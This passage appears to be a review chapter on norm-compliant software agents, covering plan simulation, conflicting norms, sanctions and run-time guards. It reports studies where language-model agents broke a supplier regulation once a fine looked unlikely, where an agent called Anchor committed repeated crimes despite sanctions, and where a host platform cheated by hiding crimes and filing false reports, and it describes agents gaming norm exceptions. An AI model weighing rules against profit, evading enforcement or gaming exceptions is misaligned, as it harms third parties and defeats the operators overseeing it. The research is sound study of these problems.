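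Dropping the goal as a last resort can also violate a norm. If a courier agent finds that every route to the locker breaks a traffic norm and gives up, it will miss its 24-hour delivery deadline. The procedure simulates only the pursuit of the goal, so it doesn't reveal violations caused by giving up.

The agent never writes new plans. Hübner and colleagues treat the plan library as a safety boundary, assuming that a developer has carefully checked its contents. The amount of protection depends on what the library allows. The grid agent's library includes moves in all eight directions and an option to wait, so the agent can produce any path. A library with fewer options would restrict the agent more, but it would also leave fewer ways to comply.

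### Entering the zone before the norm applies

In the demonstration, the norm forbids agents from being in the traffic zone after step 10. A smaller map with numbered squares shows how the procedure handles this norm.

A main street runs from square 0, where the agent starts, to its destination on square 14. The zone covers squares 6 to 12. Two other routes lead to the destination:

- A ring road leaves the street at square 5, never enters the zone and takes another 17 moves.
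- A side street leaves the street at square 9, is outside the zone after one move and takes another 8 moves in total.

The agent's first choice is always to continue along the road it is on, and its second choice is to turn off.

| Step | Main street | Side street | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Square 5 | Square 5 | Square 5 |
| 6 | Enters the zone | Enters the zone | On the ring road |
| 9 | Square 9, in the zone | Square 9, in the zone | On the ring road |
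| 10 | Square 10, in the zone | Outside the zone | On the ring road |
| 11 | Square 11, violation | Outside the zone | On the ring road |
| 17 | – | Arrives | On the ring road |
| 22 | – | – | Arrives |

The simulation follows the main street and stops at step 11, when the copy is on square 11 and the norm has come into force. The agent searches its other options and finds the two turnings. Each route uses one second choice and otherwise only first choices. Over the whole journey, the numbers add up to 18 for the side street and 23 for the ring road, so the agent takes the side street. It drives through part of the zone lawfully and arrives five steps sooner than by the ring road.

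An agent that treated the zone as permanently closed would take the ring road. An agent that looked only one move ahead would do worse than either. It would find nothing wrong until it reached square 10 at step 10, when going forward, going back or staying put would all leave it in the zone at step 11.

The agent in the demonstration behaved in a similar way. It used the zone until step 10 and finished outside it, on a shorter path than the one that avoided the zone completely. Hübner and colleagues then changed the norm so that it applied only before step 10. The agent waited six steps and took the direct route. They didn't change the agent's program for either norm, and its plans don't mention norms.

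They also write an obligation for the same agent. If a portal is less than five squares from the destination, the agent must visit it before arriving. Arrival is the deadline, so a simulated arrival without a visit counts as a violation, and the agent looks for a route through the portal.

### Why simulation is cheap and search is expensive

An agent has only one first choice in each state, so a simulation of n moves produces n new states, and the time it takes grows linearly with n. A search has to consider several options in each state. With b options in each state and a search d moves deep, there can be

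b × b × … × b = bᵈ

sequences of choices. With two options and 10 moves, there are 1,024. With eight options, there are more than a billion. The agent therefore runs the simulation first and starts a search only if the simulation ends in a violation.

The search need not reach the goal. In the 2025 version, it stops at the first state from which the agent's first choices lead to the goal without trouble. On the street map, the ring road is the nearer turning, so a search that stopped at the first solution would miss the faster side street. The 2026 version collects a set of solutions and compares them, which can take more searching.

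In tests without norms, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues counted the states an agent visited while searching grids where its first choices left it stuck behind a wall. With a straight wall, an agent that considered changing course from the start found a path of 15 moves after visiting 8,414 states. An agent that considered every point along its predicted path, and so could turn off close to the wall, visited 2,578 states, but its path took 19 moves. It also kept closer to the developer's preferences, departing from its first choice in 15% of moves, compared with 46% for the other agent. With a U-shaped wall, the agent that considered changing course from the start visited fewer states, 3,489 compared with 6,890 for the agent that could turn off later.

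The developer's knowledge can shorten the search. The destination was to the south, and removing the three northward options reduced the number of states visited by about 35% on the grid with an H-shaped wall. The researchers also compare their results on that grid, between 11,000 and 12,400 states, with the 8²⁵ they estimate for an ordinary search without pruning. This comparison is too favourable because only 2,601 squares lie within 25 moves of the start, even on an unlimited grid, so a search that kept a record of visited squares would never come near 8²⁵. Their comparison with A*, a standard guided search, is more informative, and the two methods visited similar numbers of states.

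### When the prediction may be wrong

The 2026 demonstration shows that an agent can discover a norm while running and change its route or timing before it sets off. It involves one agent on a small grid, where every action has its expected effect and nothing else changes. The agent can see the whole grid, and its simulator models the grid perfectly. Hübner and colleagues report the paths the agent took, but not how often it would break norms under less favourable conditions or how long its calculations took.

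A delay can make a compliant plan violate a norm. On the street map, the agent leaves the zone with one step to spare. If a parked van holds it up for two steps, it will still be on square 9 at step 11, which violates the norm. The ring road would have been safe, but the rule for choosing between solutions ignores how much delay each one can tolerate.

The 2025 version can handle some uncertainty. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the predicted steps and stops looking ahead when the product falls below a required level of certainty. If each step is 98% certain and the required level is 90%, the agent can look five steps ahead, because 0.98⁵ is about 0.904 and 0.98⁶ is about 0.886.

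Hübner, Burattini and colleagues tested this on a grid where walls appeared and disappeared at random. When the agent required 90% certainty and the grid changed in about one cycle out of ten, it crossed before its deadline in only 30% of runs because it spent too long searching. It did better when it required 50% certainty or less. On grids that changed more often, the agent could seldom predict far enough ahead to search. It made a random move whenever its first choice looked bad, and this often worked because the wall soon moved.

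A random move is a poor fallback for an agent that has to obey norms, because the move may violate one. The fallback would have to be an action known to be lawful, and sometimes there isn't one. Waiting is safe only outside the traffic zone.

Prediction is even harder in open systems, because an agent can copy its own program into the simulator but cannot see other agents' programs to copy them. It also needs a working copy of the norm engine and the right starting normative state, and its predictions will mislead it if the monitor applies the norms differently from that copy.

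### Planning with norms from the start

An agent can also take norms into account while it creates a plan. In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) translates norms into temporal logic formulas that restrict the sequence of states a plan may pass through. One implementation uses a planner that accepts constraints on the whole sequence, and the other writes the norms into the planner's description of the world. She tested both on a scenario based on traffic laws and connected them to 2APL, an existing platform for BDI agents.

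A planner can find a solution that no developer thought of, so it may succeed where the 2026 agent would have to drop its goal. However, it has no preferred choices to simulate and must consider many possible futures from the start, which usually takes exponential time. It may also produce behaviour that nobody has tested. A planner is therefore more useful when the plan library is small and an unexpected action would do little harm. For an agent that controls dangerous machinery, a limited library may be better, even if the agent occasionally has to abandon a goal.

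Predicted plans can also help people who write norms. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) presents a prototype in which a human controller sets how strictly an agent follows its norms and can later change this, for example to allow more risk in an urgent rescue. The software simulates the agent's plans under each setting, so policy makers can see what a policy would lead agents to do and revise it if they don't like the result.

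### Adding an action that the plan lacks

Choosing a different route is not enough if a norm requires something that the agent would never do on its own. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a rescue robot that searches a building room by room. When it joins a team, a norm requires it to announce that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another, which stops two robots from searching the same room. Other teams may have different rules, so the developer shouldn't build this one into the robot.

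Giving the robot a goal of announcing surveyed rooms wouldn't guarantee that it did so in time. Nor would a new rule, because the robot already has a rule for moving on to the next room and might apply that one first. The researchers therefore write the norm in temporal logic:

□(φ → (done(a₁) before done(a₂)))

Here φ means that the robot is in a room it has surveyed, a₁ is the announcement, a₂ is going to another room, and □ means "at all times". Software breaks this formula into simpler rules that apply to one step at a time. While the announcement is outstanding, the rules block a₂ and keep a marker that means "waiting". They also make a₁ available, even if the robot's own program would not have selected it. The robot can still do other things before the announcement, such as clearing rubble.

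This method works with many kinds of agent because it only filters and adds to the actions the agent's own program proposes. If no norms apply, the agent behaves exactly as before. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every step the agent takes complies with the norms, but the agent can still stop when every available action would break one. For example, if the robot's radio fails, it can't make the announcement and mustn't leave the room, so it would stop permanently if it had nothing else to do there.

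The method considers one step at a time, so the robot discovers this only once it is stuck. An agent that simulated the whole search could detect before entering the building that a broken radio would trap it. But the 2026 agent could make the announcement only if its library offered that option at the right moment. The two methods complement each other, and a rescue robot could use both.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

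An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards which actions tend to work in which states, and has no plan library to inspect. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) adds a supervisor to the training. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms into a logic of obligations that allows for exceptions, and a theorem prover determines whether the agent's action breaks a norm. If it does, the agent receives a punishment. The agent learns to avoid violations separately from learning its task, and Neufeld found that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment.

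After training, the agent has two estimates for each action: the reward it can expect and the number of violations it can expect. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, explains how Neufeld's agent uses them to screen its actions. Suppose the limit is 0.1 expected violations and the agent has three options:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
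| A | 10 | 0.60 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

The agent rules out A and chooses B, which has the higher reward of the remaining two. If every action exceeded the limit, it would first narrow its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations.

These estimates include likely later violations, so the agent can account for them without simulating the future. However, the estimates come from experience in training and guarantee nothing about a particular plan. The agent would also have to learn new estimates if the norms changed, whereas the grid agent could respond to a new norm at once.

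Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms, much as some agents collect rewards without doing what their designers wanted. If the traffic zone exempts vehicles that carry a patient, an agent might learn to pick up a patient just to use the shortcut. A check for violations would find nothing wrong, because the exception applies. The grid agent's early entry into the zone is easier to defend, since it only uses hours when the zone is open to everyone.

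## What does an agent do when a norm conflicts with its goals or with another norm?

The grid agent rejects every route that breaks a norm and drops its goal if no route is left. Not every agent can avoid a violation by dropping its goal. In the aerospace simulation, the service site could either buy a part from the forbidden supplier or miss its repair deadline. A check that only classified options as compliant or non-compliant would have rejected both, even though the site had to choose one.

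An agent may also have a compliant plan that requires it to give up too much. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, use the example of a researcher who has agreed to review conference papers and then faces a family emergency. The researcher may reasonably deal with the emergency first and accept some damage to their reputation from submitting the reviews late. Alechina and colleagues call an agent norm-aware if it can weigh its goals, norms and sanctions before it chooses a plan.

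### How norms conflict

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) sorts conflicts by how far the behaviours in the two norms overlap:

- **Direct:** The norms concern the same behaviour, as in "publish the data" and "do not publish the data".
- **Indirect:** One behaviour entails the other. An agent cannot publish the data without breaking "do not share the data with outsiders".
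- **Intersecting:** The behaviours overlap only in part. "Send a weekly report" conflicts with "send no personal data" only if the report contains personal data.

When two norms partly overlap, an agent can often comply with both by choosing a suitable action, and researchers disagree on whether to call this a conflict. Suppose a rescue agent must evacuate people to one of areas 3 to 6 and must not evacuate anyone to areas 2 to 4. Meneguzzi and colleagues would report a conflict, because areas 3 and 4 fall under both norms. Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, would not, because the agent can use area 5. They report a conflict only when no choice satisfies every norm and no permission makes an exception.

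Lawyers resolve real conflicts between norms with rules such as *lex superior*, under which the norm from the higher authority takes precedence, and *lex posterior*, under which the newer norm does. These rules are harder to apply in an open system, where an agent may receive norms from two organisations, neither of which has authority over the other. The agent then needs some way to compare the consequences of breaking each norm.

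### Scheduling by priority

Alechina, Dastani and Logan designed N-2APL, an extension of the BDI programming language 2APL, for agents with too much to do before their deadlines. An N-2APL agent needs the following information:

- its goals, with any deadlines
- its obligations, each with a deadline and a sanction
- its prohibitions, each with a sanction but no deadline
- its plans, each with a fixed and known duration
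- a ranking of all its goals and sanctions by importance

The agent treats an obligation as a goal that is as important as avoiding the sanction. It attaches no value to compliance itself.

Some plans, such as reviewing a paper, need the agent's full attention, so it can do only one at a time. The agent considers these plans in order of importance. It accepts a plan if it can still finish that plan and every plan it has already accepted on time, working in order of deadline. If t is the present time, rⱼ is the time that plan j still needs and dᵢ is the deadline of plan i, then every accepted plan i must satisfy

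t + Σⱼ rⱼ ≤ dᵢ

where the sum covers plan i and all the plans before it in the schedule. The agent also drops any plan that would break a prohibition more important than the plan's own goal.

Suppose the researcher has three tasks:

| Task, most important first | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 3 hours | Hour 4 |
| Review for a major conference | 4 hours | Hour 8 |
| Review for a workshop | 3 hours | Hour 6 |

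The agent accepts the emergency and then the conference review, which would end at hour 7. The workshop review has the earlier deadline, so it would have to come before the conference review. The conference review would then end at hour 10, two hours after its deadline. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction. If the workshop review took only one hour, the conference review would end at hour 8 and the agent could do all three tasks.

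Scheduling time grows with the square of the number of plans. The method is fast because it uses a strict ranking, in which one important task outweighs any number of less important ones. The agent would skip ten workshop reviews to finish one conference review. If the agent could add up sanctions, so that ten small ones might outweigh a large one, finding the best schedule would be NP-complete. Even with the strict ranking, the agent can fail to find the best schedule. If three tasks are equally important and the first leaves no time for the other two, the agent may do the first and drop the others.

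Alechina and colleagues prove that prohibitions with deadlines would also make the problem intractable, so they leave them out. An N-2APL agent therefore could not plan around a traffic ban that ends at step 10. Alechina and colleagues report no experiment.

The ranking also determines the agent's character. A "social" agent puts every obligation above its own goals, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse. Both stop working on an obligation once its deadline has passed, because they will incur the sanction anyway. That makes sense for the baker who missed the wedding deadline, but a courier programmed this way would abandon a late parcel it still has a duty to deliver.

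### Scoring each plan

An early selection rule for nu-BDI chose the first compliant plan it found. Meneguzzi and colleagues judged this inadequate, because some tasks cannot be done without violating a norm and some rewards outweigh the penalty. Their agent scores each plan instead.

The inputs are the agent's beliefs, its plan library, the effects of each action, and the norms with their activation and expiration conditions. After simulating a plan, the agent counts the norms that the plan fulfils (f) and violates (v). It chooses the plan with the highest value of

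U = B + w₁f − w₂v

where B is the value of reaching the goal, w₁ is the reward for each fulfilment and w₂ is the cost of each violation.

In the flood example, isolating area 1 activates the prohibition on evacuating people to area 2. This version of the plan ends by sending emergency services into area 1, and an obligation requires them to come from area 2, 3 or 4. The plan's own conditions leave six options, which Meneguzzi and colleagues score with B = 0 and both weights at 1.

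| Residents go to | Emergency services come from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates residents to area 3 and brings the emergency services from area 4. If that option were unavailable, the scores would be a poor guide, because the formula gives every violation the same weight. Moving residents into an unsafe area counts the same as sending an ambulance from slightly too far away. Giving each norm its own weight would fix this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

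Scoring takes more computation than the 2012 version's check of each step against each norm, because the agent must simulate every way of filling in a plan's details. Four suitable areas give six options in this example, but 50 would give 1,225. Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the software on a hypothetical evacuation, but they report no running times and leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work.

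### Constraining how an action is carried out

Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues use norms to adjust the details of a plan. Their norms constrain how an agent performs an action, without requiring the agent to perform it. In their example, an agent has to set up a refugee camp at position (X, Y). It surveys the site, clears it or pays another organisation to do so, and then builds the camp and roads. One norm requires the agent to choose X ≤ 8 and Y = 2 if it clears the site itself, but not if it pays another organisation.

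Permissions act as exceptions to obligations. If an obligation limits X to less than 30 and a permission extends this to 40, the agent can choose 35 without a violation. Using the permission may still have drawbacks for the agent, such as losing the trust of others.

The agent starts with a plan that contains alternatives, a set of rules that add or remove norms after particular actions, and a value for each act of compliance, violation or use of a permission. It then searches as follows:

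1. It takes the partly completed plan with the highest value so far and lists the norms that apply to the next action.
2. For every subset of those norms, it tests whether any choice of details would satisfy the whole subset, and discards the subset if none would.
3. For each remaining subset, it adds the value of complying with those norms and subtracts the cost of breaking the others.
4. It works out which norms the action would bring into force or remove, and continues with the next action.

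If n norms apply to an action, there are 2ⁿ subsets of them to consider, or 1,024 for ten norms. In the worst case, the total grows exponentially with the length of the plan, but the search keeps the best complete plan found so far and can stop early.

Oren and colleagues tested the method with an agent that clears bombs from a grid. It gained 10 for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It lost 100 for setting off an explosion within one square of itself, and 1 for stepping onto a square with a very dangerous bomb. When such bombs surrounded a fully compliant agent, it stayed where it was, because every move would have violated a norm. An agent that could violate norms stepped onto a square with one of the bombs, losing 1. It was then two squares from the bomb on the opposite side, which it exploded, gaining 10.

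Except in similar traps at the edges and corners of the grid, the two agents always made the same choices, so the ability to violate norms improved performance only slightly in randomly generated worlds. Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose each action on a 2.4 GHz computer.

### When a violation pays

None of these designs considers the chance of escaping a sanction. The economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence does. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of violating. If g is the gain from a violation, s is the sanction and p is the probability of detection, the agent violates the norm when

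g > p × s

Suppose an agent would gain 5, the sanction is 20 and the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected sanction is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the agent expects to come out ahead by 1 and violates the norm. The decision flips when p × 20 = 5, which gives a detection rate of

p = 5 / 20 = 0.25

The agent is indifferent when the detection rate is exactly 25% and complies when it is higher. If the rate stayed at 20%, the operator could still make the agent comply by raising the sanction above 25.

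The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An agent that thinks the detection rate is 30% will comply even if the true rate is 20%. The calculation also uses only averages, and an agent that could not tolerate losing 20 might comply at a lower detection rate.

The other designs can reach different decisions on the same facts. An N-2APL agent that ranks avoiding the sanction above the goal complies at any detection rate. A nu-BDI agent with B = 5 and a violation cost of 20 scores the violation at −15 and rejects it. If its designer had set the violation cost to the expected sanction of 4, the score would be +1. The operator of an open system cannot see which of these methods an agent uses, and can change only the sanction and the rate of checking.

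Deliberate violations can also mislead newcomers that try to learn the norms by watching others. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) presents a method that infers norms from agents' behaviour, but the method requires those agents to always comply. If agents break a norm because the benefit outweighs the penalty, an observer may conclude that the norm does not exist.

### Does a sanction turn a duty into a price?

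One objection to the cost-benefit rule is that an agent following it weighs a sanction like any other loss and ignores the harm to other people. An agent that gains 5 from a violation will make the same choice whether the harm to others is 1 or 1,000, unless the sanction reflects the difference.

Stating a penalty can also weaken a rule. In Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as a price for being late. Okamoto, Erol and Erol looked for the same effect in twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

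When the prompt stated the rule without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash, and by 4 to 12 percentage points for the other four models.

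The fine equalled the saving, so violating the norm was profitable on average if there was any chance of escaping an audit. The models that changed their behaviour acted as the cost-benefit rule predicts, but only once they had a figure to calculate with. However, the added text also described audits as unlikely, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving a figure from the effect of describing enforcement as weak.

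Under the "social" ranking, no personal goal can outweigh an obligation, so a designer doesn't have to decide how much weight each obligation should have against the agent's goals. But this ranking would also rule out violations that most people would want. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles at a disaster site, where norms govern such things as aircraft altitude. If the vehicles find a critically ill survivor, they may have to break those norms to attempt a rescue. No designer can list every such case in advance, especially in an open system.

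### Testing whether a violation is justified

An agent could be allowed to break norms for good reasons but not merely for gain. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to simulated pedestrians. Before a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, a language model assesses whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is a lawful way to get the same result. It combines the answers into a legitimacy score from 1 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, the pedestrian must comply, however much it would gain from a violation.

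With GPT-4o, pedestrians escaping a café fire broke the traffic rules in their way at 81% of opportunities, while two commuters who were running late almost never jaywalked. The researchers compared these agents with a version without the threshold and with ordinary generative agents, which have a memory and make plans but have no special method for deciding when to break rules.

| Behaviour | Full design | No threshold | Ordinary agents |
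|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Jaywalking when late, after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |
| Obeying a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |

The ordinary agents also underreacted to the fire, breaking the traffic rules at only 12% of opportunities. Their software rated the fire about as important as a red light.

The results suggest that having an agent check whether a violation is justified before it considers the benefit can prevent many selfish violations while still allowing it to escape. The evidence is limited to one simulated town, with five runs of each scenario and no cases where reasonable people might disagree about the excuse. The threshold is only an instruction in a prompt, so the model could fail to follow it. Ordinary code could make the comparison instead.

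In an open system, Yehia and colleagues' score would be the private opinion of the agent that wants to break the rule. Others would still need to examine that agent's excuse afterwards, as they did for the researcher who revealed the algae bloom.

### Duties that follow a violation

Breaking a norm may give an agent a new duty, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and must place an order if it fails to do so. Another example is the delivery marketplace's rule that a late courier must pay a fine.

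Standard deontic logic, the classic logic of obligation, cannot express these duties. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should. Couriers are never late in an ideal world, so none pays a fine for lateness. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) concludes that a logic needs several levels of preference. Delivering on time is best, delivering late and paying the fine is worse, and delivering late without paying is worst. A yes-or-no check cannot distinguish the two late outcomes because it rejects both.

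Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest a scoring method that gives a plan a small credit for repairing a violation. The credit has to be smaller than the penalty for the violation. If both were 1, a plan that broke a prohibition and repaired the damage would score 1 − 1 = 0. A plan that respected the prohibition would also score 0 if the prohibition was still in force at the end, because the software counts a prohibition as fulfilled only when it expires.

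A duty to repair can change whether an agent violates the norm in the first place. Suppose the violation that gains 5 also creates a duty, even if nobody detects the violation, to make a repair that reduces the gain by 2. An agent that intends to make the repair expects 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so it complies with the norm. An agent that would make the repair only if caught expects 5 − 0.2 × 22 = 0.6, so it still commits the violation.

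Agents that learn from punishment have difficulty with duties that include a fallback. If an agent should do *a*, or failing that *b*, but is punished equally for *b* and for an unrelated action *c*, it has no reason to prefer *b* to *c*. Neufeld leaves open whether an agent can learn to handle such cases without further help from the normative supervisor. When an agent causes a conflict itself, Neufeld suggests punishing every available action, but by different amounts, so that the agent also learns to avoid such situations.

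A designer can check how an agent will behave after a violation by putting it in that position. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a test of an agent with a duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. The researchers forced it to move north, towards a playground, and verified that it then had a duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it could try again. Testing only the compliant route would have missed this second duty.

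## When can a system prevent violations by blocking actions?

The operator of an open system can prevent a violation when an agent needs the operator's software to act, as agents usually do to place a bid, open a door or read a record. The operator can put a check in that software and refuse a forbidden action, whatever the agent has decided about the norm. An agent can also check its own plans, but that protects others only if it acts on the result, and the operator can't see whether it does.

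### What a guard is

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) calls such a check a guard. It models the system as a finite set of states joined by possible moves. Given the history h, the sequence of states the system has passed through so far, the guard returns the set G(h) of states the system may enter next and blocks every other move. Like a monitor, the guard needs the history because earlier events can determine whether a move is lawful.

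Ideally, a guard prevents every violation and allows all compliant behaviour. Alechina and colleagues call this perfect enforcement. The guard must also always allow at least one move, or the system deadlocks.

The guard in their analysis has a complete, accurate record of the past and a full diagram of the possible moves. Its only limitation is its window, the number of moves ahead that it computes.

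### When one step ahead is too late

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction must not enter a pedestrian square, and cannot stop or reverse. It has two routes:

junction → lane → square

junction → ring road → ring road → …

| Robot's position | Possible moves | Allowed with a one-step window | Allowed with a two-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Lane, ring road | Lane, ring road | Ring road |
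| Lane | Square | None | Never gets here |
| Ring road | Ring road | Ring road | Ring road |

The one-step guard lets the robot enter the lane, because being in the lane is lawful. The robot's only move from there is into the square, so the guard must then either permit a violation or cause a deadlock. The two-step guard detects at the junction that the lane leads only to the square, and blocks the robot from entering the lane.

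A longer lane would need a larger window. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, the forbidden state is three moves from the start, and a guard that looks two moves ahead causes a deadlock. The window may have to be as large as the number of states, because the guard must find a loop, like the ring road, that the system can follow forever without a violation. If the robot could always stop where it was without breaking the rule, a window of one move would be enough.

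The designer can also do the looking ahead in advance. The method starts with a list of forbidden states and repeatedly adds any state whose exits all lead to states on the list. Here the square goes on first and then the lane, but the junction stays off because the ring road is safe. If B is the finished list, the guard is

G(h) = {s′ : the system can move from its current state to s′, and s′ is not in B}

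This guard checks only one move ahead, but it prevents every violation of the norm as long as the system doesn't start in a listed state. If the robot is already in the lane when the rule takes effect, no guard can prevent that violation.

Alechina and colleagues prove that blocking actions can prevent violations of norms of the form "at all times, X", where X concerns the current state and a fixed number of later ones. The computing time grows at most in proportion to the number of states multiplied by the number of moves, so 1,000 states and 5,000 moves would take about five million steps. However, ten robots with 100 possible positions each have 100¹⁰ joint states, far too many to list. In an open system, the operator would also have to update the diagram of states and moves whenever a newcomer could do something not included in it.

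Checking a handwritten guard is much harder. If the guard and the norm are both temporal logic formulas, deciding whether the guard enforces the norm is PSPACE-hard, and the general method can take doubly exponential time. Alechina and colleagues therefore derive the guard from the norm, so that it allows a move whenever at least one compliant continuation remains. For any safety norm, a designer can compute a window with which this guard enforces the norm perfectly, without having to verify the guard separately.

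### Why prohibitions suit blocking and obligations do not

A system can enforce a prohibition by refusing the forbidden act. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) shows more generally that software can suppress actions to enforce every safety property expressible in the logic μHML, without interfering with compliant behaviour.

A guard has the same problem as a monitor when an obligation has no deadline. However long a robot has waited, it could still deliver its parcel at the next step. The guard could forbid waiting after the fifth step, but that would rule out later deliveries, which the norm allows. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard with a large enough window can enforce such a norm whenever compliance is possible, but in general no guard can do so perfectly.

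A deadline solves this problem in the model, because the guard can forbid waiting once there is just enough time left to deliver. But the model assumes that the system always makes another move, so the robot has to deliver when delivering is the only move left, whereas a real agent can do nothing.

Suppose the courier has 24 hours to deliver a parcel and the delivery takes three hours. If the courier asks at hour 18 for another job that would take four hours, the marketplace can work out that 18 + 4 + 3 = 25 and refuse, which prevents that job from causing a missed deadline. If the courier goes home instead, the marketplace has no request to refuse, so it cannot prevent the missed deadline by blocking an action.

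Some systems can block prohibited actions and also carry out required ones. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) studies software that enforces privacy law. The designer specifies which events this enforcer can observe, suppress or cause. If an application has to request permission before each use of personal data, the enforcer can suppress any use that lacks prior consent. If the database also gives the enforcer a command for erasing records, the enforcer can meet a duty to erase by issuing that command.

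Hublet and colleagues call a policy enforceable if some enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times, and transparently enforceable if it can do so while intervening only when necessary. Both properties depend on the system as well as the policy. For example, a duty to erase data would be unenforceable if the data were on a computer that the enforcer could not command.

### The case for regimentation

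Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, avoids the problems of false reports and of agents that escape fines by returning under new names.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok language model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings. The table gives totals for each rule over five runs of three simulated days. One agent, Anchor, has its own column because it was instructed to create conflict.

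| Rule | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 251 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 |

Blocking was bound to produce zero crimes because the software refused every call to the four crime tools, so the results for sanctions are more informative. The other agents committed fewer crimes under sanctions, but Anchor did not. Victims reported few crimes in these runs because they had to walk to the police station. When the researchers let victims report from anywhere, victims reported about a third of crimes, and Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

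However, the sanction was too small to outweigh the gain from crime. An intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, less than the gain. Deterrence would have required a reporting rate above 80/210, or 38%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an adequate sanction would have failed. Anchor might have ignored an adequate sanction too, though, since it described being reported as more conflict and not as a loss in its written reasoning.

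The evidence is also narrow. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used one model and tested a protocol and rule system they had helped design. Results varied widely between runs, from 2 to 123 crimes under the rule with certain proof.

Two further results show the limits of blocking actions. In an earlier set of runs, the software limited how many crimes of each type the agents could commit. In one run, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching, so a system has to block every harmful action, not only the most common one. In another, the software blocked all crime, but seven of the ten agents still ran out of energy and died, so preventing violations was not enough to keep the town going.

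### The case against regimentation

The operator can't block what happens outside its own software, as with the bank's cheques. The duty to return library books within two weeks is another example, from Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre's *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

Even when a command passes through the software, blocking it may not prevent the harm. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) discusses software that checks agents' commands to a building's equipment. The software can refuse a command that would make a flat too cold, but the flat may still get too cold if the weather changes or the model of the building is wrong. Ghoroghi therefore argues that every refusal must leave the equipment under a certified fallback controller, and that the system must keep monitoring after it permits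 a command.

Permitted commands can also interfere with one another, since each may use some of the building's spare electrical capacity and leave less for the next. If the guard considers requests one at a time, agents have a reason to claim capacity before others do. Ghoroghi concludes that the guard also needs a rule for sharing the capacity. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment.

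A guard also blocks justified exceptions that its designer did not write into the norm. The warning about the algae bloom was one, and *Governing Governance* (2017) mentions a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency.

Regimentation reduces agents' autonomy. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) criticised most systems of this kind for relying on constraints that severely limited what agents could decide. An agent cannot take a forbidden action even when it knows something that makes that action the best one. Fewer agents may also be able to join, since each must submit its actions in a form the guard can check and must cope with refusals. A simple program that expects every action to succeed may get stuck at the first refusal.

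Participants must also trust whoever runs the guard. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing their agents among three organisations and letting Anchor's organisation run the platform. When this host was honest, no crimes occurred. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let Anchor commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It also upheld all 55 false reports it had filed against other organisations' agents.

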